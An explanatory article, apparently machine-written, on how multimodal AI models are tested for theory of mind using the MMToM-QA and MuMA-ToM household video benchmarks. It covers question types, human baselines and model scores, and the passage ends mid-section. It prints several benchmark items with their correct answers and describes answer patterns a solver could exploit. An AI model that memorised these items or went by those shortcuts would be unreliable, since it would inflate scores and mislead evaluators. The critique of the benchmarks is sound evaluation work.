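# Inferring beliefs, goals and social intentions from video plus dialogue: what multimodal models get right and where they fail

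## What does it take to read someone's mind from video and speech?

Theory of mind is the ability to explain what other people do by attributing beliefs, goals and intentions to them. Psychologists have studied it in children for more than forty years, and computer scientists now also test it in multimodal models, which are language models that take images or video as input alongside text. The two main tests are set in ordinary homes. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows a model one person searching a home for an object. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows it two people who may talk, help each other or get in each other's way.

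In one scene from MuMA-ToM, Kevin asks Jessica if she knows where the magazine is. She says she found one in the bedroom cabinet. Kevin goes to the bedroom, opens the cabinet and finds no magazine. Either Jessica lied to him or she was mistaken.

The video alone shows a man opening a cabinet, but not what he is looking for or that anyone sent him there. The dialogue on its own contains a question and a helpful-sounding reply, with no hint that the reply is untrue. Together they show that Jessica's directions were wrong, but two explanations remain possible: she wanted to keep Kevin from the magazine, or she meant well and was mistaken about where it was. Shi and colleagues' question adds the premise that Jessica knows what is inside the cabinet. This rules out an honest mistake, so the most likely answer is that she was trying to prevent Kevin from finding the magazine.

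This scene illustrates most of the terms used in these tests. A *belief* is what a character takes to be true, here about where the magazine is. A *false belief* is one that differs from the facts. Kevin presumably has one from when he trusts Jessica until he opens the cabinet door, but it is unclear whether Jessica shared it. A *goal* is what a character is trying to get or do, usually finding or placing a household object. Kevin's goal is to find the magazine. A *social goal* is a character's intention to help with another's goal, hinder it, or act independently of it.

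*Belief of goal* means what one character thinks another character is trying to achieve. Kevin has told Jessica what he wants, so her belief about his goal is easy to infer. If he had been opening drawers in silence, she might have thought he was looking for the remote control. If she had then carried the magazine out of the room, she would have hindered him without meaning to. The same behaviour fits several combinations of belief, social goal and belief of goal, so Shi and colleagues have to specify what Jessica knows before they can ask what she intends.

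People infer what others want and believe all day. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of seeing a woman search expectantly through her purse and supposing that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. There is less agreement about what it would mean for a machine to have this ability. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) argues that the field built models and benchmarks without first defining the ability rigorously. The household tests use a narrower standard, under which a model succeeds if it picks the answer that best explains what the characters did, regardless of its internal workings.

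### The false-belief task

The idea behind these tests goes back to an experiment that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, whose abstract is reproduced in *Theory of Mind*, an entry in PsychTable's online catalogue of psychological traits. Children aged three to nine watched a character put an object somewhere and leave. The object was moved while he was away, and the children had to point to where he would look for it when he returned. None of the three- to four-year-olds answered correctly in both stories, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the older children. The four- to six-year-olds who answered incorrectly could usually remember where the object had started, so forgetting explains little of the failure. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith staged a similar plot with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out, Anne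 moves it to a box, and the child says where Sally will look.

The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If the marble had stayed in the basket, a child could answer correctly by pointing to the marble, without thinking about Sally. Bloom and German (2000) explain that a child who predicts behaviour from a belief that differs from reality understands that the mental state, rather than the state of the world, causes the action.

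Wimmer and Perner also tested a case close to Jessica's. In a continuation of the story, the character wanted either to tell a friend the truth about where the object was or to deceive a rival. Children who had correctly predicted where he would search saw, 85% of the time, that he would send the friend to the old place and the rival to the new one, where the object really was. Because his own belief was false, his attempt to lie would give the rival the true location. In a separate story, the children had to recognise a character's convenient remark as a lie. Four- to five-year-olds did so 28% of the time and five- to six-year-olds 94%.

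Researchers still disagree about what passing a false-belief test proves. Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs* reports Arizona State University research concluding that young children rely on what a person could perceive and do not yet understand belief itself. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most researchers still think children gain this understanding in the preschool years. The dispute also applies to machines, because a program could follow the rule "she did not see it, so she will get it wrong" without representing anyone's belief.

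### Seeing, tracking, inferring

Answering the question about Jessica involves three tasks. The first is to establish that Kevin opened the bedroom cabinet and took nothing from it. This is hard to see because the objects are small and a character's body often hides them.

The solver also has to track who could see or hear each event. Jessica heard Kevin's question, so she knows what he wants. The solver learns from the question's premise whether she ever looked inside the cabinet. In MMToM-QA, a character can observe the objects in the same room, except those inside closed containers. A solver that loses track of such limits may assume a character knows something that the observer knows but the character never saw or heard, an error known as perspective leakage.

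The last step is to infer the mental state that explains the behaviour, such as the belief and intention that would together lead someone to say what Jessica said. Some programs do this explicitly by finding the beliefs and goals that would make the observed behaviour most likely, a method called inverse planning.

A wrong answer does not show which step the model got wrong. Suppose a model answers that Jessica was trying to help. It may have misread the video and concluded that Kevin took a magazine out of the cabinet. It may have understood the events but assumed, contrary to the premise, that Jessica didn't know what was in the cabinet. Or it may have gotten all of this right but counted any reply to a question as help. Each error needs a different fix.

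### How a model takes in video

A multimodal model receives a video as still frames, which software picks, usually at regular intervals. A vision encoder, a neural network for images, divides each frame into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connector then converts these lists into tokens, the units a language model also uses for text. The language model processes the frame and word tokens in one sequence and generates its answer.

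*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, follows this common design. It samples two frames per second, up to a limit of 128 frames for most of its training. In clips longer than about a minute, the 128 frames are therefore spaced further apart.

The order of the tokens also matters. *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the tokens of all the frames come before the text. Each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. The question's tokens can therefore draw on the frames, but the frames are processed without information from the question, so nothing yet marks the magazine as the relevant object. Clark and colleagues let the visual tokens draw on one another in both directions and report that this improves accuracy.

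Each video frame takes up tokens in the model's input sequence, so designers limit how many frames they sample and how many tokens each one uses. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, mentions a system that reduces each frame to as few as two tokens. Google's *Video understanding*, the developer guide for its Gemini models, gives a default of one frame per second, and Google Cloud's *Video understanding* lists a default of 70 tokens per frame. With these defaults, a 36-second clip, the average length in MuMA-ToM, becomes 36 frames and roughly 2,500 tokens.

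The original experiments often sampled video much more sparsely. Jin and colleagues gave the models GPT-4V and LLaVA only eight and six frames per video, respectively, although each question's video averages about 1,900 frames. If a hand reaches into a cabinet between two sampled frames, the model receives no image of it. Several recent Gemini models can instead read the request first, then choose which parts of the video to inspect and at what frame rate. However, Google reports the benefit for long videos, and the clips in MuMA-ToM are short.

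MuMA-ToM presents speech as text. The characters' lines appear as captions in the video, and the conversation also serves as the text input. For models that accept only still images, Shi and colleagues added notes on when each exchange took place, to match the words to the frames. Models therefore don't have to recognize the characters' spoken words or interpret their tone of voice.

### What a score means

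Both household tests are multiple choice, and accuracy is the share of questions on which a model's choice matches the answer key. Chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing, is 50% on MMToM-QA, which has two options per question, and 33.3% on MuMA-ToM, which has three. A score of 50% is therefore no better than guessing on MMToM-QA but well above chance on MuMA-ToM.

On a small set of questions, a score slightly above chance may be luck. Someone who guesses at random on 100 two-option questions will score between about 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so a score of 56% on such a set is weak evidence of skill. A score far below chance indicates a consistent mistake.

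Jin and colleagues wrote each question with two options, neither of them certainly true or false, and the correct answer is the one that is significantly more likely given what the solver can observe. They then tested a sample of the questions on human volunteers, and the majority chose the correct answer to every question in the sample.

### Why simulated homes

Most earlier tests of machine theory of mind used only text or only video. The text tests retold or extended the false-belief story, and the video tests typically showed simple animations of figures pursuing goals.

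Written stories make it easier to infer what people are thinking. A sentence such as "Sally leaves the room" states the event and makes clear who will miss whatever happens next. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review, relays further criticisms of text as material for learning social interaction: it suffers from reporting bias (what writers choose to mention is not a fair sample of what happens), lacks explicit expressions of mental states, and often adopts the viewpoint of an all-knowing narrator. Models trained on enormous amounts of text may also pass tests by matching patterns, and Jin and colleagues point to earlier findings that language models often fail on trivial variants of common tests. They add that the usual text tests leave out goals altogether.

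Animated tests have no narrator, but Shi and colleagues object that they lack the realism of people acting in physical surroundings. Household video with text restores much of what narrated and animated tests leave out, such as cupboards that hide things and information given partly in the picture and partly in the words. Such tests remain scarce, and in 2026 Cuzzolin still described MMToM-QA as a rare multimodal benchmark.

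Filming real people is expensive and raises privacy problems, as Jin and colleagues note. Video also doesn't record what a person believes. Both teams therefore generated their videos in VirtualHome, a simulator that Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) built on a video-game engine and described in *VirtualHome*. The original version had six furnished homes with an average of 357 objects each. Short programs control the characters. One program, for example, makes a character walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit down and watch. The simulator logs the time of every action, the character's pose and the outline of each object in view.

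These logs record the true state of the room but not what anyone in it is thinking. Puig and colleagues assumed that a character had access to all information about the home, so it could not hold a false belief. The two tests limit what a character knows and add a planner, a program that chooses the character's actions based on its goal and beliefs. In MMToM-QA, a belief is a set of probabilities for finding each object at each location, and the program revises them as the character looks around.

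For MuMA-ToM, Shi and colleagues also give each character a social goal and a starting belief, which may be correct, false or spread evenly over the possibilities. When two characters are in the same room and one is uncertain enough about where its goal object is, it asks the other. The other answers in line with its own belief if its social goal is to help, and contradicts that belief if its social goal is to hinder. Because the researchers set the social goal before the character speaks, they know which statements are lies. A planner, not a person, chose every step, although both teams cite a 2020 study that found activity simulated in this way to resemble human behaviour.

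## How is a model tested on one person searching a home?

Every video in MMToM-QA shows one simulated person walking through an apartment in search of an object, such as a bottle of wine or a cupcake. Jin and colleagues made 134 of these videos, which average 1,462 frames and 36 actions, and generated 600 questions about them. Half the questions are about what the person believes, and half are about what the person wants. Researchers were still using the test in October 2026, when *Who Knows What* included it alongside MuMA-ToM.

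For each question, the solver gets a text and a video clip that stops at the moment the question is about. One part of the text lists, room by room, what is in or on each piece of furniture, including the contents of closed cabinets. The other part lists what the person has done so far, such as opening the oven and closing it again. An average apartment has about 16 containers and surfaces and 26 objects.

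The solver therefore has more information than the person in the video. For example, the only cupcakes may be in the microwave, according to the text, while the person, who has not looked there, searches the living room. Many of the questions depend on this difference, which also makes it easy to attribute the solver's information to the person, a mistake called perspective leakage.

### Why a question fixes the goal or the belief

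An action rarely reveals a goal or a belief on its own. A woman who reaches for a fridge door may want wine and think there is some inside, or she may want an apple and think there is one inside. An observer who knows what she wants can infer what she believes about the fridge, and knowing what she believes helps narrow down what she wants.

Jin and colleagues' belief questions therefore supply a goal. One begins "If Elizabeth has been trying to get a bottle of wine" and asks whether she thinks there is wine in the fridge. This goal is hypothetical, and Elizabeth may be programmed with a different one. A goal question offers two objects and asks which one the person has been trying to get. One of the four types of goal question also states a belief, while the other three require the solver to infer the person's beliefs from what she has already seen.

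### Three types of belief question

There are 100 questions of each belief type. In a true-belief question (type 1.1), the person is about to open a container that holds the object. In one example, Elizabeth has searched the oven and four kitchen cabinets and is about to open the fridge, which contains a bottle of wine. If she wants wine, she probably thinks there is some in the fridge, since otherwise she would have little reason to open it.

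False-belief questions (type 1.2) differ only in that the object is not in the container. In one example, Jennifer is about to open a cabinet in the living room, and the solver is told to assume that she wants a cupcake. The only cupcakes in the apartment are in the microwave. The more probable answer is still that Jennifer thinks there is a cupcake in the cabinet. The solver has read a list of the cabinet's contents, but Jennifer has not. A solver that answers from the list will get Elizabeth's question right and Jennifer's wrong, so comparing scores on the two types can show whether a model confuses belief with fact.

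In a belief-tracking question (type 1.3), the evidence comes from earlier in the search. Charles passes the fridge without opening it, opens and closes two kitchen cabinets, then heads for the dishwasher. If he has been looking for salmon, he probably thinks there is none in the fridge, because he still hasn't found any and isn't going back to check. The text mentions the cabinets and the dishwasher, but only the video shows that he passed the fridge.

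### Four types of goal question

There are 75 questions of each goal type. In type 2.1, the person is walking towards a container that holds one of the two objects, after seeing the other and leaving it. For example, James opened a fridge containing two apples, closed it, and is now approaching a living-room cabinet that contains a bottle of wine. He is more likely to want the wine than an apple, because he could have taken an apple from the fridge.

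Type 2.2 is the question type that states a belief. In one example, Mark walks towards a kitchen cabinet that contains a water glass, but according to the question he thinks there isn't one inside. The model must choose whether he is more likely to be looking for a water glass or a cupcake. The cupcake is more likely, since he would not look for a glass where he thinks there isn't one. The cabinet contains no cupcake, so on this reading Mark won't find what he wants there.

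The clip in type 2.3 continues until the person has looked inside the container. Mary opens a cabinet that holds a bag of chips and closes it without taking anything. She might have been looking for chips or a condiment bottle, but she would have stopped searching if she had wanted the chips, so the condiment bottle is now the better answer. The same inference works for James's apples. According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the standard reading is that a person who passes over a visible object is unlikely to want it.

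In type 2.4, the solver has to think about where the person is going next. William opens and shuts the first kitchen cabinet, then walks towards the fifth. The two options are a dish bowl and a wine glass. There is a dish bowl in the dishwasher, further along in the direction he is heading, and Jin and colleagues intend the solver to notice that his path could take him there. But the cabinet he has just shut contains a wine glass, so a solver could answer this example with the reasoning from Mary's question and ignore his direction.

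### Emily and the wine glass

Jin and colleagues introduce the test with an example question meant to require both inputs. Emily starts in the bathroom, walks to the kitchen, opens and closes the sixth cabinet, and then goes towards the fourth. The question is whether she has been trying to get a cupcake or a wine glass.

In the video, Emily can see a wine glass on a kitchen table but walks past without picking it up. When the clip ends, she could be heading for the cabinets on the left side of the room or about to check the microwave. The video doesn't show where the cupcake is.

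The text supplies that fact. There is a cupcake in the microwave, and the cabinets hold only water glasses, a bottle of wine, a condiment bottle and a bag of chips. Emily has not yet searched the microwave, and she is still searching. She also left the wine glass when it was within reach, so the cupcake is the more probable goal.

Jin and colleagues write that a model must combine the video and the text to choose this answer confidently. A solver who is unsure whether Emily noticed the wine glass does need the video, which shows her passing it. But according to the text, the glass is on a kitchen table and Emily walked into the kitchen. A solver who knew that these characters see everything in a room that isn't in a closed container could rule out the glass from the text alone.

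### Making the videos and questions

To generate a video, Jin and colleagues' program picks an apartment, a goal and a starting arrangement, and a planner then chooses the person's actions. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2020) built the planner for *Watch-And-Help*, a test in which an AI system watches a character do a chore and then helps with it.

The planner assumes that the character knows which objects exist but not where they are, and it starts with every possible location equally likely. After each update to these probabilities, it uses them to draw one possible arrangement of the home. It then searches for a plan that would work in that arrangement, carries out the plan's first action and starts again. This is why a character like Jennifer might look for a cupcake in a living-room cabinet, when a real person would probably start in the kitchen.

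Puig and colleagues also added a rule that the character closes a container if the goal object is not inside, or once it has taken what it needs. They included the rule because people tend to close cupboards at home. The rule also makes Mary's behaviour strong evidence of what she wants. A real person who wanted the chips might see them, close the cabinet and come back for them later, but a character following this rule would take them before closing it.

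Puig and colleagues checked whether the planner's behaviour looked human by asking eight people to rate videos of household tasks on a five-point scale. Characters controlled by the planner averaged 3.38 and characters controlled by real people averaged 3.72. The difference was not statistically significant, but with eight raters and 30 tasks, the study could easily have missed a modest one. Some raters said the planner's characters occasionally searched the rooms in a counter-intuitive order. The tasks were chores such as setting a table, whereas MMToM-QA is about finding things. Jin and colleagues did make a small extra test set with characters controlled by people.

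The questions come from a program that Jin and colleagues call an "ideal observer". It starts with all the goals and beliefs the character might have and eliminates any belief that conflicts with what the character has seen. For each remaining pair of goal and belief, it runs the planner and eliminates the pair if the resulting actions differ from the character's. (The paper's appendix describes eliminating the pairs that match, which must be a slip.) The correct option comes from the remaining pairs and the wrong option from the eliminated ones. The program then limits each moment in a video to one question and balances the number of questions of each type.

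The answer key therefore depends on how the planner behaves. It is right about people only if they search in roughly the same way, so the human study described below is an important check.

Templates turn the simulator's log into stiff written descriptions, such as "There is nothing inside the 1st kitchencabinet". GPT-4 then rewrites them in more natural and varied English without changing their meaning.

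### Training data and test conditions

Jin and colleagues also provide 1,000 training videos with records of the scene, the objects and the person's goals and beliefs, but no example questions. A model can use the videos to learn how someone with a given goal and belief behaves in a home. It then has to apply that knowledge to a kind of question it was not trained on.

The test can be given with both video and text, with text only, or with video only. The text-only condition can be used to test language models that cannot process images, but it leaves out details of the person's movements, such as which way she is facing and what she walks past. In the video-only condition, the solver can't know what is inside unopened containers, and the camera misses some other parts of the scene.

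### How well people do

Jin and colleagues recruited 180 participants through Prolific, a website for paid online research. They sampled 120 of the 600 questions, covering all seven types, and had five people answer each question in each condition. Participants given both inputs answered correctly 93.0% of the time.

| Question type | Situation | Questions in the test | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
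| 1.1 True belief | About to open a container that holds the object | 100 | 95.8% |
| 1.2 False belief | About to open a container that does not hold it | 100 | 96.7% |
| 1.3 Belief tracking | Passed a container earlier and has not gone back | 100 | 100% |
| 2.1 Goal, true belief | Heading for an unseen object after leaving another | 75 | 90.0% |
| 2.2 Goal, false belief | Heading for a container, with a stated belief about it | 75 | 91.7% |
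| 2.3 Goal, updated belief | Opened a container and took nothing | 75 | 83.3% |
| 2.4 Goal, future actions | On a path that could lead to a distant object | 75 | 88.9% |

People averaged 97.5% on belief questions and 88.5% on goal questions. The sample had about 17 questions per type, so differences of a few points between types may be chance. The nine-point gap between beliefs and goals is less likely to be. People did at least as well on false beliefs as on true ones, as one would expect of adults.

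The lowest score was on questions like Mary's, with five out of six answers matching the key. This score may be lower because people allow for behaviour the planner rules out, such as noticing the chips and leaving them for later.

The 93.0% is the average accuracy of individual participants. A majority vote of the five people who answered each question would have scored 100%, which suggests that individual errors were mostly slips or differences in judgement rather than faults in the answer key.

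### Limits of the design

All the videos show someone looking for an object. Jin and colleagues list this as a limitation and hope to add other concepts, including emotions and desires. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that the test also leaves out higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what someone else believes and so need at least two people. *SoMi-ToM* (2025), which introduces a test based on the game Minecraft, criticises the single viewpoint and the simple tasks. It also notes that earlier multimodal tests do not follow a model's judgements continuously as a task unfolds.

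Offering only two options makes scoring easy but leaves out part of the problem. The model only has to choose whether a cupcake or a wine glass is more likely. A robot watching Emily would have to come up with the cupcake without being given options, in an apartment with about 12 kinds of object. The model also does not have to act on its answer. *MindPower* (2025), a later test, has models answer in their own words and then decide what a robot should do, because multiple choice does not reflect how a robot acts independently.

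The fixed question types also create patterns that a model could exploit. In types 1.1 and 1.2, the correct answer is always that the person thinks the object is in the container, while in type 1.3 it is always that the person thinks it isn't. In type 2.2, the correct answer is always the object the stated belief does not mention. Other tests have similar weaknesses. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that two simple rules answer 87% of the questions in ExploreToM, a text test. One is to name the only room the story mentions or emphasises, and the other is to name the last container mentioned.

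Withholding example questions gives some protection, because a model cannot learn the pattern from questions it has never seen. When Jin and colleagues put two worked examples in GPT-4's prompt, its text-only accuracy on type 2.2 rose from 42.7% to 100%. GPT-4 may have learned the pattern from the examples, but with the same prompt it scored only 39% on false beliefs, where an equally simple rule would have worked. The protection may have weakened since Jin and colleagues posted the text version of the questions on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing datasets, because newer models could have been trained on it.

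Yi and colleagues object more broadly that MMToM-QA and similar tests mainly measure whether a model can parse a description and keep track of what changes. In their experiments, GPT-4o came close to human accuracy once a program did the record-keeping. In the question about Mary, the record would include that she saw the chips and closed the cabinet. The model would then only need to infer that she probably doesn't want them.

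On the written version of the test, models are compared with a human score of 82.5%, which Jin and colleagues' participants achieved with the text alone. A model described as near human on that version may therefore still score well below the 93.0% that people reach when they can also watch the video.

Shi and colleagues object that the text and the video in MMToM-QA each cover all aspects of the activity and the home, which makes it hard to tell what a model learned from which. Their objection holds for James's question, where the text alone includes both the apples in the fridge and the fact that he closed it. But the text for Charles's question never mentions that he passed the fridge, so the overlap is considerable but incomplete, and it varies from question to question. A correct answer from a model given both inputs is therefore weak evidence that it used the video.

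## How is a model tested on two people who talk and act?

A test with one person in an apartment doesn't cover how people lie to, misunderstand or hinder each other. MuMA-ToM, which Shi and colleagues presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2025, puts two people in the apartment. They talk in 150 of its 225 interactions and say nothing in the other 75.

These scenes come with 900 three-option questions, 300 each on belief, social goal and belief of goal. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same counts, but *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) gives 202, 202 and 496, respectively. Scores by question type may therefore not be comparable between papers that sort the questions differently.

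The scenes are short, with videos averaging about 36 seconds and texts averaging 136 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. Shi and colleagues kept them short so that the test would measure reasoning about mental states and require little searching through long text. The four apartments each have more than 300 objects, but the characters' goals involve only 17, such as a book or a remote control. The training set has 1,030 videos labelled with actions and goals but, as in MMToM-QA, no example questions.

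### Splitting the scene between text and video

In the scenes with conversation, such as the one with Kevin and Jessica, the text is the dialogue and the video shows what the two people do. In the silent scenes, the text describes part of the event and the video shows the rest. The part described in text comes first or second at random.

Unlike MMToM-QA, whose text lists the contents of every cabinet and most of what the person does, MuMA-ToM gives no such inventory, because people rarely get one in real life. A solver has to work out where things are from what the characters do with them. If someone takes a carrot out of the fridge, the carrot must have been there. The text can also help with details that are hard to see. If a character picks up something too small to identify and the text mentions juice, it is probably the juice.

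Shi and colleagues wanted each input to contain information the other lacks, so that they could tell what a model had to combine. They only partly achieved this. The video also shows the dialogue as captions, so a model that reads them could follow a conversation scene without the separate text. Two of the three example questions discussed below can also be answered without the video.

Shi and colleagues also released written descriptions of the full scenes, including the true actions and utterances. Researchers can give a model these descriptions instead of the video, which helps separate errors in seeing from errors in reasoning.

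### What must the speaker believe?

Suppose Alice clears a book off Bob's desk. She may be tidying up or hiding it from him. If Bob has just asked her where the book is, she is more likely to be hiding it. Shi and colleagues use this example to show how speech can narrow the possible motives for an action.

Even with dialogue, a character's behavior often has more than one explanation. An observer has to consider three things: where she thinks the object is, whether she wants to help, and what she thinks the other person wants. Each question is about one of these, and the scene or a stated assumption settles the other two. When John asks Mary where the beer is, she learns what he wants. Her belief about the beer and her social goal are still unknown to the observer, so a question about one has to include information that settles the other.

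Mary tells John that there is a beer on the coffee table. The table below lists what she must have believed, given her intention and what John finds.

| Mary's intention | John finds the beer there | John finds no beer there |
|---|---|---|
| To help | She believed it was there, and she was right | She believed it was there, and she was wrong |
| To hinder | She believed it was somewhere else, and she was wrong | She believed it was somewhere else, and she was right |

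Mary believed the beer was on the coffee table if she wanted to help John, and somewhere else if she wanted to hinder him. John's search shows only whether her belief was correct.

John's search matters more when the question states what Mary knew but not what she intended. Given that she knew where the beer was, she was helping John if he found it and hindering him if he did not.

### Mary and the beer

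In Shi and colleagues' example of a belief question, John finds the beer on the coffee table. The solver must assume that Mary has been trying to hinder him and choose where she was least likely to think the beer was: on the coffee table, in the kitchen cabinet or in the fridge. The answer is the coffee table. Mary meant to send John to the wrong place but was wrong about where the beer was, so she helped him by accident.

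To answer correctly, a model needs to understand only that Mary knows what John wants. Shi and colleagues write that it must also understand that he follows her directions and that he finds the beer. But a model that has read the dialogue and knows that Mary wants to hinder John can already tell that she didn't believe what she told him. The video shows that her belief was false, but this doesn't change the answer.

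### Jessica and the magazine

The example of a social-goal question uses the magazine scene. The options are that Jessica was trying to help Kevin, trying to keep him from finding the magazine, or indifferent to his goals. Given the premise that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet, the answer is that she was trying to keep him from finding it.

This question needs the video, because the same dialogue and assumption would indicate helping if Kevin had opened the cabinet and taken out a magazine.

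Liao and colleagues use a version of this scene to explain why speech is difficult evidence. Kevin takes Jessica's reply as a report of where the magazine is, so he searches the cabinet. An observer who knows what Jessica believes can also treat her reply as an action that may reveal what she intends.

The assumption about Jessica's knowledge makes the question fair, but it also makes a shortcut possible. In Qian and colleagues' program, directions count as evidence of helping if they lead to the object and of hindering if they lead away from it. This rule would be unreliable in ordinary life, where people often give wrong directions in good faith, but it works here because the question rules out an honest mistake. A solver that saw whether Kevin found the magazine could therefore answer correctly without considering Jessica's belief.

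The indifferent option may never be correct. It is wrong in all four social-goal questions that Shi and colleagues print with full answer options, and they say they balanced the correct answers between cooperative and adversarial behaviour. If so, a solver who notices this has a 50% chance of guessing right, compared with 33.3% when guessing among all three options.

### Sarah and the book

The example of a belief-of-goal question has no dialogue. According to the text, David picks up a book, carries it to the bedroom and puts it on the desk. The video shows Sarah moving it to the coffee table. The solver has to choose the most likely of three explanations:

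- Sarah believed the desk was where David wanted the book, and she moved it to help him.
- She believed he wanted it on the coffee table, and she moved it to hinder him.
- She believed he wanted it on the coffee table, and she moved it to help him.

Only the last explanation makes sense. Taking the book away from where David wants it would not help him, and putting it where he wants it would not hinder him. The solver doesn't have to know where David really wanted the book, because Sarah may be mistaken about that and still be trying to help.

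Each option pairs a belief with a social goal, and the question has a single best answer only because a fourth combination is missing. Sarah might have believed that David wanted the book on the desk and moved it to annoy him, which fits the events just as well. The first option also mentions that Sarah moved the book to the coffee table, so a careful reader could find the consistent explanation without watching the video.

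### Most likely and least likely

Some questions ask for the most likely option and others for the least likely, with "MOST" or "LEAST" in capitals. Formally, a solver scores each option by how well it explains the scene, then picks the highest-scoring option for a MOST question and the lowest-scoring one for a LEAST question.

The question about Mary has to use LEAST because a MOST question would have two equally good answers. If she wanted to hinder John, she probably thought the beer was in the kitchen cabinet or the fridge, and nothing in the scene favours one over the other. If she wanted to help, she thought the beer was on the coffee table, and the question would have to use MOST because the cabinet and the fridge would be equally unlikely.

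The correct answer in both cases is the coffee table, the place Mary named. If all the belief questions follow this pattern, a model could get them right by matching the options to the dialogue, without inferring what anyone believes. That might help explain why one older model, LLaVA 1.6 34B, scored 93.6% on belief questions but 37.2% and 27.5% on the other two types.

Changing "most likely" to "least likely" in a social-goal question reverses the answer. If Jessica knowingly sends Kevin to the wrong place, hindering is most likely and helping is least likely. A model may understand the scene perfectly and still answer incorrectly because it overlooks one word. Liao and colleagues audited 121 mistakes that a reduced version of their program made on three tests, and attributed six to a reversal of "most" and "least".

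### Making the scenes

To create a scene, Shi and colleagues' program picks an apartment, places objects around it and puts the two characters in their starting rooms. For each character, it also draws a goal of finding or moving an object, a starting belief and a social goal. A planner then chooses their actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible sequences of moves and favours those that turn out well.

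The method for producing speech comes from Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, who designed it for a household robot that has to decide when to talk. The robot can share a fact or ask for one. Before sharing a fact, it estimates how its human partner would act with and without that information, and calculates

value of speaking = KL(plan after hearing the fact ‖ plan before) − C

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and C is a fixed penalty for interrupting. The robot speaks only if the result is above zero. If its partner is already heading for the right cabinet, mentioning the cabinet would change nothing, so the robot stays silent. To decide whether to ask a question, the robot makes the same comparison using its own plans.

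Ying and colleagues assumed that the two people would cooperate. Shi and colleagues adapted the method to include characters who hinder by contradicting their own beliefs. Their program treats a character as uncertain enough to ask a question when the entropy of the character's belief is above a set threshold. Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest when every location seems equally likely.

These rules limit the kinds of deception in the test. A character who wants to hinder the other lies about a location. Real people can also claim not to know, give a vague answer or say something true but misleading.

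In the silent scenes, by contrast, the two characters want to put the same object in different places, so one moves it after the other has set it down. Sarah may therefore simply want the book on the coffee table for herself, which is not among the options. The program is also supposed to include only one object of the relevant type in these scenes, but David carries two books to the desk in the full version of the text, so the rule seems to have failed there.

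The language model GPT-4o then turns stiff exchanges such as "Where is X?" into everyday speech and writes a description of the whole scene from the log of actions and utterances. For a silent scene, the solver receives part of this description as its text. GPT-4o also fills in the names, objects and places in question templates that the researchers wrote.

### How well people do

Shi and colleagues recruited 18 people through Prolific, a tenth as many as in the MMToM-QA study. They sampled 90 of the 900 questions and collected three answers to each, or 270 in total.

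| Question type | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Belief | 98.9% |
| Social goal | 94.4% |
| Belief of goal | 87.1% |
| All | 93.5% |

The overall figure is the average for individual participants. The majority chose the correct answer to 89 of the 90 questions (98.9%), so people generally agree with the answer key, at least on this sample. That isn't always true of tests of social reasoning. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked 117 people to judge items from nine existing tests and found that their answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time. Many of those items were about opinion or taste, such as whether a remark was supportive, so disagreement was more likely.

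The exact percentages are less certain because the samples are small. If the 90 questions were spread evenly over the three types, each type has about 90 answers. If those answers were independent, the 87.1% for belief of goal would be compatible with a true figure between about 79% and 93%. The actual uncertainty is greater because each person answered several questions. The gap between belief and belief of goal is probably real, but the seven-point gap between social goal and belief of goal could be due to chance.

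Even a real gap would be hard to interpret. The printed belief and social-goal questions ask what someone meant "when giving information", so they only make sense for scenes with conversation, but the example about Sarah comes from a silent scene. If the whole test follows this pattern, people may have found the belief-of-goal questions harder because they had to combine a narrated half with a filmed half.

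The overall human score of 93.5% is compatible with a true figure between about 90% and 96%. That range is far above chance, but it is too wide to tell whether a model that scores 91% or 95% is worse or better than people. This problem is common. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 studies of human performance on AI tests and concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to compare people and models reliably. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests of models that handle images and language, and found human baselines in only 49.

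### Limits of the design

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their test is limited to scenes at home with at most two people, whose only social goals are to help, to hinder or to act independently. They plan to add more people, other settings and videos of real events.

The behaviour in MuMA-ToM is also simulated. Shi and colleagues defend its realism by citing the 2020 rating study of household chores, but that study is no evidence that people lie to or hinder each other as the characters do.

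## Do models combine what they see with what they read?

To test whether a person or model uses both video and text, researchers can remove one and see whether the score falls. Jin and colleagues did this on MMToM-QA, where people scored 93.0% with both, 82.5% with the text alone and 68.9% with the video alone. None of the four multimodal models tested in 2024 showed a comparable benefit from having both.

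| Solver | Video and text | Text only | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0% | 82.5% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4V (GPT-4 for text only) | 44.0% | 48.0% | 46.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.7% | – | 50.8% |
| Video-LLaMA 2 | 40.2% | – | 46.0% |
| LLaVA | 43.5% | – | 42.2% |
| GPT-4 with written captions of the video | 56.2% | 48.0% | 40.5% |

Random guessing would score 50%. On 600 questions, a score can vary by about four points in either direction by chance, so GPT-4V did about equally well with and without the text.

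### What a gain from the second input would show

If a model scores higher with both video and text than with only one of them, the added input contained useful information and the model used some of it. But the model may not have combined the two to answer any single question. Its score would also rise if it answered some questions from the text alone and others from the video alone.

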